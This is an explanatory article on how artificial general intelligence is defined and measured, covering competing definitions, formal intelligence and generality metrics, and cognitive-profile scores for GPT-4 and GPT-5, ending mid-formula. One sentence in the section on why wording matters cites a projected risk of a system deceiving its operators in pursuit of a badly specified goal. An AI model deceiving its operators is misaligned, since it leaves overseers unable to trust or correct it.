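# Measuring general intelligence in AI systems: what benchmarks, tools and connected data sources can show

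## What does it mean to call an AI system generally intelligent?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Researchers and companies have used the term for more than two decades without agreeing on a much more exact definition. They differ over which abilities count and which people to compare with, and some would measure how fast a system learns instead of what it can already do. Much of the evidence they argue over comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare AI systems. A benchmark might be a thousand exam questions with an answer key, or a batch of faulty programs that count as repaired once they run correctly. The score describes performance on those tasks. To treat it as a sign of general intelligence, researchers must also decide what general intelligence is and which system the score belongs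 to.

### Model, harness and system

A sales manager at a wholesale firm might ask an AI assistant which of the customers who complained in March have ordered less since then. The complaints are in a mailbox and the orders are in a sales database. The assistant is built around a model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text but cannot access the mailbox or the database by itself. The harness is the software that passes inputs to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

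The harness gives the model the question and a list of tools, which are outside programs it can call. The model requests a search of the mailbox for complaints from March. The harness runs the search and adds the emails to the model's input. The model extracts the customers' names from the emails and writes a database query. The harness runs the query and returns the order figures, and the model writes the reply. The system consists of the model, the harness, the written instructions, the tools, and the connected data sources, which here are the mailbox and database.

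If a system relies on a database to answer a question, disconnecting the database leaves it unable to answer, even though the model has not changed. A harness that retries failed queries might also raise the share of right answers without changing the model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, recommends testing the system as a whole, including its built-in tools. Developers often do not disclose how their products work internally, the parts may not be cleanly separable, and a score for the model alone would be a poor guide to the product that people use.

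They concede that, awkwardly, the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the harness around it, rather as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A question about a historical event tests a system's memory if it has no internet access, but tests its ability to search if it has a search engine. At the very least, Burnell and colleagues want the people in the comparison group to have the same tools. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't settle whether the database made the wholesaler's assistant more intelligent or only gave it more information.

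### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper warning that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off a new arms race. His definition covered AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", could learn general knowledge and reason with it, and would be usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind (quoted in Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*).

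The phrase did not spread from Gubrud's paper, which Ben Goertzel learned of only some years after he began using the term. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date this to 2001.) The book described AGI as a system with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created.

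Goertzel liked that the term "artificial general intelligence" echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests aim to measure, but he had doubts about the word "general". He pointed out that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, because each handles some problems better than others. Some can still be more general than others. Generality in this sense is how evenly a system's ability extends across different kinds of task, which is separate from how well it does any one of them.

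### Four ways to define AGI

The most literal approach compares the machine with a person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth ("versatility") and depth ("proficiency") of its mental abilities, and breaks this down into ten cognitive abilities adapted from human psychology. The standard is a single adult, so the definition does not require a machine to know all of medicine, law and engineering, because no one person does. It also leaves out motor skills and specialised professional know-how. Hendrycks and colleagues call the target "human-level" AI as opposed to "economy-level" AI, and say their measure does not directly predict automation.

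François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, objects to using skill as the measure of intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3*, from his organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that a developer with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at almost any task, which hides how well the system copes with anything new. Chollet's formal definition therefore treats intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires skill over a range of tasks, after allowing for what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had of the task, and how far the task departs from that experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing a new card game equally well, one after ten hands and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by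 this definition.

OpenAI's Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues see the appeal of an economic measure, but they note that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no well-defined price. Law or custom may also keep a capable system out of a job, they add, so that its economic value never appears. OpenAI's own wording has varied too. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to systems "generally smarter than humans", and *Our principles* (2026), by its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

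Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replace the single threshold for general intelligence with a grid. One axis is performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. For written English, those people are literate adults fluent in English. The other axis is generality, which they define as the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard.

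| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system | Name for a general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | Competent AGI |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | Expert AGI |
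| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The Go program AlphaGo | Virtuoso AGI |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Artificial superintelligence |

A general system reaches a level when it meets that standard on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. It must be able to learn new skills, while physical skills add to its generality but aren't required. The rating depends on whether the system can do the tasks, regardless of how it does them or whether anyone has deployed it. The grid still lacks a list of tasks and a pass mark. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a finer scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a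 compendium of such measures, they object that the grid classes systems only as "narrow" or "general", and they offer five degrees of generality instead.

Superintelligence usually means an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Level 5 of the grid requires slightly less of a general system, which must outperform the best human by any margin on a wide range of tasks. AlphaFold does not meet either definition, since it beats every scientist at only one task. Writers do not always distinguish AGI from superintelligence. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a definition of AGI as AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which most people would call superintelligence.

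### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a developer has trained a successor to the wholesaler's assistant on records of nearly every paid occupation. The new system does most of that work without supervision, and better than the people who did it before. But it needs thousands of examples to learn a card game that a teenager learns in an evening, and it retains nothing from one conversation to the next.

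Under the OpenAI Charter, this system is AGI if "work" excludes manual labour. Morris and colleagues suspect that it does, since OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. Under ARC Prize's definition the system is not AGI, because it learns far less efficiently than a person. It also fails Hendrycks and colleagues' standard, because it falls short on one of their ten abilities, storing new long-term memories. Whether it counts as AGI on Morris and colleagues' grid is unclear. It may well outperform the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it can learn new skills, though slowly. Morris and colleagues require that ability for generality, but leave open whether a system must pass tests of it to reach a given level.

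Conversely, a system that learned as efficiently as a person but had not yet learned a trade would meet ARC Prize's definition and fall far short of the Charter's.

Definitions of AGI differ widely in the performance they require. Morris and colleagues place several of them on their own scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of that year were already AGI, which corresponds to level 1, the level of an unskilled beginner. Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, corresponds to level 2. OpenAI's definition, which is based on replacing labour, better fits level 4, the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

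### Judging the definitions themselves

If the definitions conflict, one might ask which of them is fit to settle a public dispute. J. E. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a procedure for this called DAF-AGI. It grades a candidate definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- Operationalizability: could competent parties turn the definition into a test and agree on the outcome?
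- Generality: does it demand breadth, either across domains fixed in advance or through transfer to conditions for which the system had no preparation?
- Explicitness on autonomy: does it state whether a system must set its own goals, or whether answering prompts is enough?
- Reference standard: better than whom, and at what?
- Procedural stability: will the rule mean the same thing in later years, with any changes applying only to future results?

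A sixth item is an ungraded audit that records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies success, what outside check or appeal exists, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones refuses to add the grades into a total, arguing that a single number would hide the disagreements the procedure is meant to expose.

The grades below cover the four approaches already described and a looser one, common in public debate, that defines AGI as outperforming people at many cognitive tasks.

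| What the definition counts | Test | Generality | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of performance and breadth (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Match with an educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
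| Efficiency of learning (ARC Prize) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones also considers the view that no single definition of AGI is available or desirable. Aguilera Briones gives this view a low grade for testability and no grade on the other criteria, because it sets no threshold to grade.

No approach rates high on every criterion. The Charter's wording leaves open which occupations count, and at what quality, cost and degree of supervision. The levels rate lower because nobody has yet built the benchmark they require. The bottom two rows have identical ratings even though their definitions measure quite different things, so the procedure can show that both definitions are usable but gives no basis for choosing between them.

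Aguilera Briones then applied the framework to a composite claim, drawn from arguments made in 2023–2025, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks. This evidence could support the AGI label only under the loose definition, and only if the chosen tasks are accepted as broad enough. It did not support the label under the definitions based on levels, matching an educated adult, or learning efficiency. The claim could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI had replaced labour on a large scale. These findings apply to the systems covered in the paper's 2024 and 2025 sources, not to those of late 2026.

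The problem was that the phrase "well-educated adult" can set two different standards. Someone making the claim can compare a system with such an adult on separate tasks of their own choosing. Hendrycks and colleagues instead require it to match the adult's full profile of abilities, including the weak areas. The claim meets only the looser standard but gains credibility from the stricter one. A defender might reply that the stricter definitions are absurdly demanding for a machine that already does most of what an educated adult is paid to do. Aguilera Briones grants that this reply has force, but treats it as an argument about which definition to use, which speakers should make openly while disclosing their interests.

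Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, graded them and wrote the test claim, and concedes that nobody has checked whether independent raters would give the same grades. The table is therefore one reader's judgement. The split in the verdicts is more reliable, because anyone can compare it with the published definitions.

### Why the wording matters

A public claim that AGI has arrived can be true under one definition and false under another, even when people agree on the facts about the system. Burnell and colleagues blame this lack of clarity for people both underestimating and overhyping current AI.

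The definition also matters to policymakers because different thresholds bring different dangers. Morris and colleagues associate Expert AGI with job displacement and economic disruption. They expect most of the extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, to emerge at the Virtuoso and superhuman levels. A law that takes effect "at AGI" could therefore come into force before either kind of danger appears or after both have appeared.

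Payments and licensing rights have already depended on the definition of AGI. According to public reporting recounted by Aguilera Briones, partnership terms dating from 2019 gave OpenAI the initial decision on whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration, while Microsoft kept certain exclusive rights until AGI arrived. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones, without giving a public reason. Two companies can renegotiate a clause that no longer suits them, but a government that has copied someone else's definition into its own rules has no part in those negotiations. Aguilera Briones argues that states should at least keep the expertise to contest a threshold they have adopted from others and to refuse revisions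 to it.

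## How can generality be separated from skill at many tasks?

Most definitions of AGI require breadth, which a long list of skills does not guarantee. Suppose an examiner sets 100 tasks, ten in each of ten fields such as law, chemistry and cookery, and grades the tasks within each field from 1 (easiest) to 10 (hardest). One system, the all-rounder, solves only the five easiest tasks in every field. Another, the specialist, solves every task in five fields and none in the other five. A plain average gives both 50%, but the all-rounder can handle easy tasks in all ten fields, while the specialist fails even the easiest tasks in half of them. Researchers have tried to capture such differences in formulas, but these measure quite different things.

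### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses well-known informal definitions of human intelligence into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent chooses actions, and the environment responds with observations and rewards. In one example, the agent is a player who guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and the environment is the coins and a payout of one dollar for each right guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess. The player can learn the goal from the rewards without having it explained in words, so the same set-up works for a person, a rat or a program.

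The score adds up an agent's results over a vast collection of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, and μ (mu) is one environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, also called its Kolmogorov complexity. A trillion zeros in a row have a low K, because a short loop can print them. A trillion random digits have no such shortcut.
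- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.
- Σ means "add up", here over every such environment that a computer could in principle simulate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. They base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an intelligence test would mark 58 wrong. Weighting by simplicity rewards agents that reason as most people do here. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie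 intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. The choice of weights matters because it can change how the same agents rank.

The formula penalises narrowness. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, and not an especially simple one. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions. 90% of the time it takes the action that looks best, and otherwise it acts at random. This learner would lose to Deep Blue at chess but score higher on universal intelligence, since it can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every environment it might be in and picks the action with the greatest expected reward, has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter don't know how high a person would score. Much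 of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they accept that some learning algorithms might do better.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because that requires knowing the shortest program that produces each environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell which of those will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter accept that they have a definition and not a test. Legg and Veness (2011) proposed a workable approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, noting that the original is computable only "asymptotically", meaning in the limit of unending calculation.

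Even an exact score wouldn't separate generality from skill, because an agent can raise the total either by coping with more kinds of environment or by collecting more reward in those it already handles.

### The Anytime Intelligence Test

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) explains why it is hard to build a test by sampling environments at random, limiting the playing time and finding a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity (K). With Legg and Hutter's weights, an environment with a K of 1 would come up half the time, and the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the weight. Many simple environments are also useless for testing. For example, an environment that gives the same reward whatever the agent does cannot distinguish a highly intelligent agent from one acting at random.

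The choice of "reference machine", in effect the programming language the programs are written in, is a further problem. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any K, enough for a translation program, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. A small shift matters little for long programs, but it can completely reorder programs of four bits or fewer, which carry nearly all the weight.

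Hernández-Orallo and Dowe responded with the Anytime Intelligence Test, which an examiner can stop at any moment and still have a rough score. They replace K with a measure that a computer can calculate: the length of the program plus the logarithm of its longest response time over a limited number of turns. They use only environments in which the agent can always still affect its reward. Rewards range from −1 to +1 and are balanced so that random behaviour earns zero on average. The examiner starts with very simple environments and short time slots, then increases the complexity and the time to suit the examinee, so that in principle one procedure could test agents of any speed or intelligence.

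With a simple average, an agent could act at random until it got lucky, then stop and keep its good average. The version of the score that accounts for time therefore counts less and less of the agent's record the longer it sits idle, until the score falls to zero.

The examiner still has to choose a reference machine and ends up with one number. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe questioned how much such a number could show. They imagined one agent that solves every problem below 20 bits of complexity and none above, and another that does reasonably well on all problems, and they were not sure that the first was more intelligent.

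### Why skill can be bought

A high score may also reflect the work of an agent's builders. In the late 1990s Hernández-Orallo built a test from letter series of measured complexity, such as "a, d, g, j", which continues with m. People's scores on it correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But according to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, later work showed that a program specialised for the purpose could score reasonably well on some typical IQ tests. They took this as a sign that the letter test, too, had important limitations.

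François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which ARC Prize uses, separates generality from skill by measuring how efficiently a system learns instead of how skilled it is. The measure takes into account the novelty of the tasks, the system's experience, and its "priors", which include anything its designers built in.

Suppose a freight company wants software to read customs forms. Its developers collect 5,000 labelled copies of each of 200 forms, and the software learns to read them almost perfectly. When one country redesigns its form, accuracy on that form collapses until the developers collect another 5,000 copies. They could repeat this for every form in the world, and the software would gain a skill each time, but it would be no better at coping with a new form than it was at the start, because the developers would be doing all the adapting. Deep Blue's skill came from priors its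 engineers built in rather than from data. Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

The argument against treating skill as intelligence is convincing, but intelligence may involve more than efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, questions whether the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence can be reduced to learning efficiency, though it accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of intelligence. An experienced doctor who now learns slowly may still reason very well about a patient.

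The definition is also hard to apply. It uses the same mathematics of program length as universal intelligence, so its exact values can't be calculated either, and outsiders who don't know a model's training data cannot estimate its experience. Testers can partly get around this by setting problems that no training data is likely to cover. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles apply his account in this way.

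A list of results doesn't show how quickly a system learns. The all-rounder in the opening example could have solved its 50 tasks after a week's lessons because it learns quickly, or after a million examples from every field despite learning slowly.

### Plotting success against difficulty

Another approach looks at how a system's skills are distributed rather than how it acquired them. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, split general intelligence into two numbers, capability and generality. Capability is roughly the level of difficulty an agent can reach. An agent is fully general, in their sense, if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low.

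The agent whose scores vary least from task to task is not necessarily the most general, as a small example in their paper shows. Two agents both average 0.625 on six tasks, with variances of 0.016 and 0.203. The first agent's scores are more even, but it fails one kind of problem every time, at every level of difficulty. The second is reliable on easy items and does much worse on harder ones, so its scores vary because the tasks differ in difficulty.

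So the calculation begins with a graph. Let h be the difficulty of a task and ψ(h) the share of tasks at that difficulty which the agent solves. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues then define:

- Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve.
- First moment: M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh, which grows when the successes lie at higher difficulties.
- Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²).
- Generality: Γ = 1/S.

If an agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, the curve is a single downward step, 2M equals Ψ², and the spread is zero. If it instead fails some of the easy tasks and solves the same number of hard ones, Ψ stays the same but M and the spread increase.

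In the 100 tasks, level 1 covers difficulties from 0 to 1, level 2 from 1 to 2, and so on up to 10. The all-rounder's curve stays at 1 up to difficulty 5, then drops to 0. Its capability is 5 and its first moment is 5²/2 = 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0. The specialist solves five of the ten tasks at every level, so its curve is flat at 0.5 from 0 to 10. Its capability is also 5, but its first moment is 0.5 × 10²/2 = 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. The table also includes a contrarian system that solves only the five hardest tasks in every field. The last column shows generality rescaled to run from −1 to +1, with 0 for a flat line.

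| System | Plain average | Capability Ψ | Spread S | Generality Γ | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | 50% | 5 | 0 | Infinite | +1 |
| Specialist | 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Contrarian | 50% | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

The metric can distinguish systems with the same average score without sorting tasks into fields, so examiners don't have to decide whether biochemistry belongs with chemistry or medicine. However, a system that solved a random half of the tasks at every level would have the same flat curve as the specialist, and so the same score, even though the specialist is narrow and the other system is merely erratic. To tell them apart, examiners have to check which tasks each system failed.

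High generality is useful because it makes an agent predictable. Once a perfectly general agent has solved a task, a user can trust it with any easier one, provided the measure of difficulty is reliable. The metric is most vulnerable to problems with that measure. Suppose the examiner ranked all 100 tasks by difficulty on one scale instead of within each field, and the tasks in the specialist's five fields ranked as the easiest. The specialist's curve would then be a perfect step, and it would score as fully general without having learned anything new.

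Real data show a milder form of the same problem. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues scored 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species. They first counted a flower as difficult if its nearest neighbours in the data belonged to other species, and then if a decision tree needed many steps to classify it. A different program came out as the most general under each definition. The researchers recommend deriving difficulty from the task itself, such as the number of items to remember or the amount of distortion in an image. Difficulty can also be inferred from how other agents perform, but then a system's score may depend on which other agents took the test.

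Their results for people, animals and machines are suggestive, though the AI systems date from 2021 or before. On letter series, two programs based on arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the 48 people. The programs solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but missed simpler series of other kinds. On recognising distorted pictures of objects, people were both the most capable and the most general, ahead of macaque monkeys and six neural networks. On another benchmark, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general. Generality usually did not fall as capability rose. Only one of 13 analyses showed a notable decline, for the iris programs under the first measure of difficulty.

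All of these scores describe skills that the agents already had, so a developer with enough data for every field could achieve generality much as the freight company achieved accuracy. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that the method might deal with this, but the tasks would have to be learning tasks, whose difficulty depends on how much instruction and practice the learner gets and which earlier skills it needs. The curve would then show how evenly a system learns. They describe this as a research programme for years to come.

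### The case for measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would rather evaluators stopped asking about intelligence. They find three assumptions behind most intelligence tests for AI: generality, that a system should do well on many kinds of task; stability, that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters; and realism, that intelligence is a real inner capacity which explains success across tasks. They would keep generality and drop stability and realism.

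Part of their evidence is that models rank differently on different tests. A model that beats another on ARC-AGI may not beat it on LMArena, where people say which answers they prefer, or on practical tasks such as answering questions. This is a good reason not to read too much into one score, but it doesn't show that ARC-AGI fails to measure intelligence, because people may prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

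Dhar and colleagues also offer a thought experiment about three engineers who build sports robots. The first trains a robot on handball, badminton and polo and gets a flexible player. The second trains one only on handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third tries to capture a single "athletic intelligence" and finds that the sports make incompatible demands. The story shows that an engineer can aim for breadth without believing in an inner essence. But the comparison is rather unfair, since the first robot has practised polo and the second has not. Dhar and colleagues also assume the third engineer's failure more than they demonstrate it.

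Dhar and colleagues' better argument is that two systems can have the same average when one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest, so an evaluator who sees just the average cannot predict how either will do on a harder or easier set. This is the same problem as in the opening example, and it is a good reason to report the whole curve. But they begin by defining generality as expected performance across tasks, which is the plain average that gives the all-rounder and the specialist the same 50%.

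They then introduce a measure of spread, which they credit to the 2021 metric, but the formula they print is different. It measures how far an agent's successes scatter around their own average difficulty, rather than how far they depart from a clean step. On the 100 tasks, it correctly ranks the all-rounder (spread 3.2) as more general than the specialist (6.5), but it also gives the contrarian a spread of 3.2. A system that solved all 100 tasks would have a spread of 9.1 and so count as the least general of the four. The argument for looking at the shape of the curve still holds, but only with the original formula.

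Success on many tasks might still come from a real general capacity. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and statisticians can extract a common factor from such patterns. Dhar and colleagues reply that the correlations could come from overlap between the tasks, in which case intelligence adds nothing to the explanation. "Intelligence may exist", they write, but evaluators gain nothing in practice by invoking it. That seems right for someone choosing a system for a known range of work. It is less obviously right for someone predicting how a system will do on work that nobody has yet tested, because knowing about a common cause of success, if one exists, would help them predict.

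### General over which tasks?

Ben Goertzel's worry about the word "general", that no real intelligence is totally general, has a mathematical counterpart. Suppose a program has seen the digits 0, 0, 0 and must guess whether a 0 or a 1 comes next. Only two four-digit sequences of 0s and 1s begin this way, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. If both count equally, either guess is as good as the other. The same reasoning applies to longer sequences, so when every possible pattern counts equally, no predictor does better on average than random guessing. No system could then be more general than another, so the term AGI would not describe anything.

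Researchers usually don't require a general system to handle all possible tasks equally well. Legg and Hutter exclude environments that no computer could simulate, partly because most of those would have little structure for any agent to learn, and give more weight to the simpler environments that remain. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to give more weight to tasks that take fewer resources to solve. Dhar and colleagues ask only for a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of the evaluation. They also favour using many tasks because, if the tasks are independent draws from the intended range, the error in an average shrinks roughly with the square root of their number, so 100 tasks give an estimate about ten times as precise as one. Definitions of AGI that refer to people limit the tasks to those humans can do or learn.

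Any of these restrictions defeats the objection, because the world that people and machines work in is far more regular than a random string of digits. But "general" then has meaning only relative to a chosen set of tasks, and a convenient choice can make almost anything general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their metric to the 12 programs in the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship in Reykjavik, treating each program's opponents as its tasks and the opponents' final scores as the difficulty. The winner, Zappa, won every game except a surprising draw with the last-placed program, Fute. If it had won that game too, it would have scored as perfectly general even though it could only play chess.

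## What do tests modelled on human cognition measure?

If "general" has meaning only relative to a chosen set of tasks, the choice should not depend on what a particular machine does well. One solution is to borrow the tasks from psychologists, who have spent more than a century testing people on abilities ranging from vocabulary to reaction time. Hendrycks and colleagues published a framework that does this in 2025, and Google DeepMind published another in 2026. Both produce a cognitive profile, with a separate score for each mental ability. Hendrycks and colleagues also add the scores into a total.

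### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, classifies human mental abilities. It is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test scores that rise and fall together. For example, if people with large vocabularies also tend to do well on tests of general knowledge, but the link between vocabulary and rotating shapes in the mind is weaker, a psychologist can treat vocabulary and general knowledge as signs of one broad ability and shape rotation as a sign of another.

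Kevin McGrew's version of the theory, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises, has three levels of abilities. The lowest level has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering a string of digits. The middle level has 16 broad abilities, such as short-term memory, and the top level is g, the general factor.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, but also refer readers to its critics. Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time moved towards CHC in the 1990s and 2000s. AI researchers have begun to copy those tests too. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) adapts a children's intelligence test into ten interactive subtests for AI agents, with difficulty levels for ages 6 to 16, and combines the results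 into an IQ.

Hendrycks and colleagues reduced 16 broad abilities to ten domains. They left out six that are physical, sensory or specialised, including smell, touch and motor skill. They split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, and merged two kinds of speed into one.

The list of domains has the advantage that psychologists drew it up before anyone was arguing about AGI. As Aguilera Briones points out, nobody can quietly drop a domain after seeing a system fail it. But only the theory is independent in this way, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose the tests and the weights themselves, with AI in mind.

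### The ten-domain score

Each domain is worth 10%, and Hendrycks and colleagues equate a full score of 100% with AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts that most well-educated people have met | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6% | 10% |
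| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, working out what others believe | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
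| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of the 30-point gain came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and another 13 points came from reasoning and mathematics. Neither model could store new long-term memories.

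GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on the storage tests for linking facts, remembering the gist and exact recall. In these tests, a tester might introduce the system to several fictional people, teach it a cipher or give it a 3,000-word story. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the tester opens a new session, with search and other outside tools switched off, and asks who the botanist was or how the story ended. The session must be new because the system could otherwise look back at the earlier text.

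Elsewhere in the finer breakdown, a system can score zero and still have some of the ability being tested, because it often has to pass a threshold to earn any credit. The two points for visual reasoning require more than 80% on each of several benchmarks. One is SPACE, which tests spatial skills such as mental rotation. GPT-5 scored 70.8% on a subset of SPACE, compared with an average of 88.9% for people, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). So GPT-5 got zero for visual reasoning even though it could do a good deal of it. To earn the four points for avoiding invented facts, a model must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on a factual quiz called SimpleQA. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30%, but a model that gave them to 6% would also have got zero.

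For inductive reasoning, Hendrycks and colleagues compare the system directly with people. They use two private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker finds the piece that completes a pattern of shapes. A system gets one point if it reaches the human median and two if it reaches the 90th percentile. It can get these points twice, once for puzzles shown as pictures and once for the same puzzles described in words.

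The published ten-domain scores are for models that are now out of date. In August 2026 the score's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* was still using the original scores that November. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, when AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined whether it was AGI. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 would beat GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran in a harness that let it work as an agent, but doubts that it would reach 100% on the ten domains. This guess is reasonable, but it is not a measured score.

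In October 2025, Khoja, a co-author of the ten-domain definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought long-term storage would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024.

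### What a plain average hides

The total is an average of ten equally weighted domain scores, so it hides unevenness, as the plain average did for the all-rounder and the specialist. GPT-5's total of 57% does not show that it had full marks in two domains and none in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and nothing for long-term storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains.

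A different kind of average can at least make the total respond to such a gap. The generalised mean of ten scores is

M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

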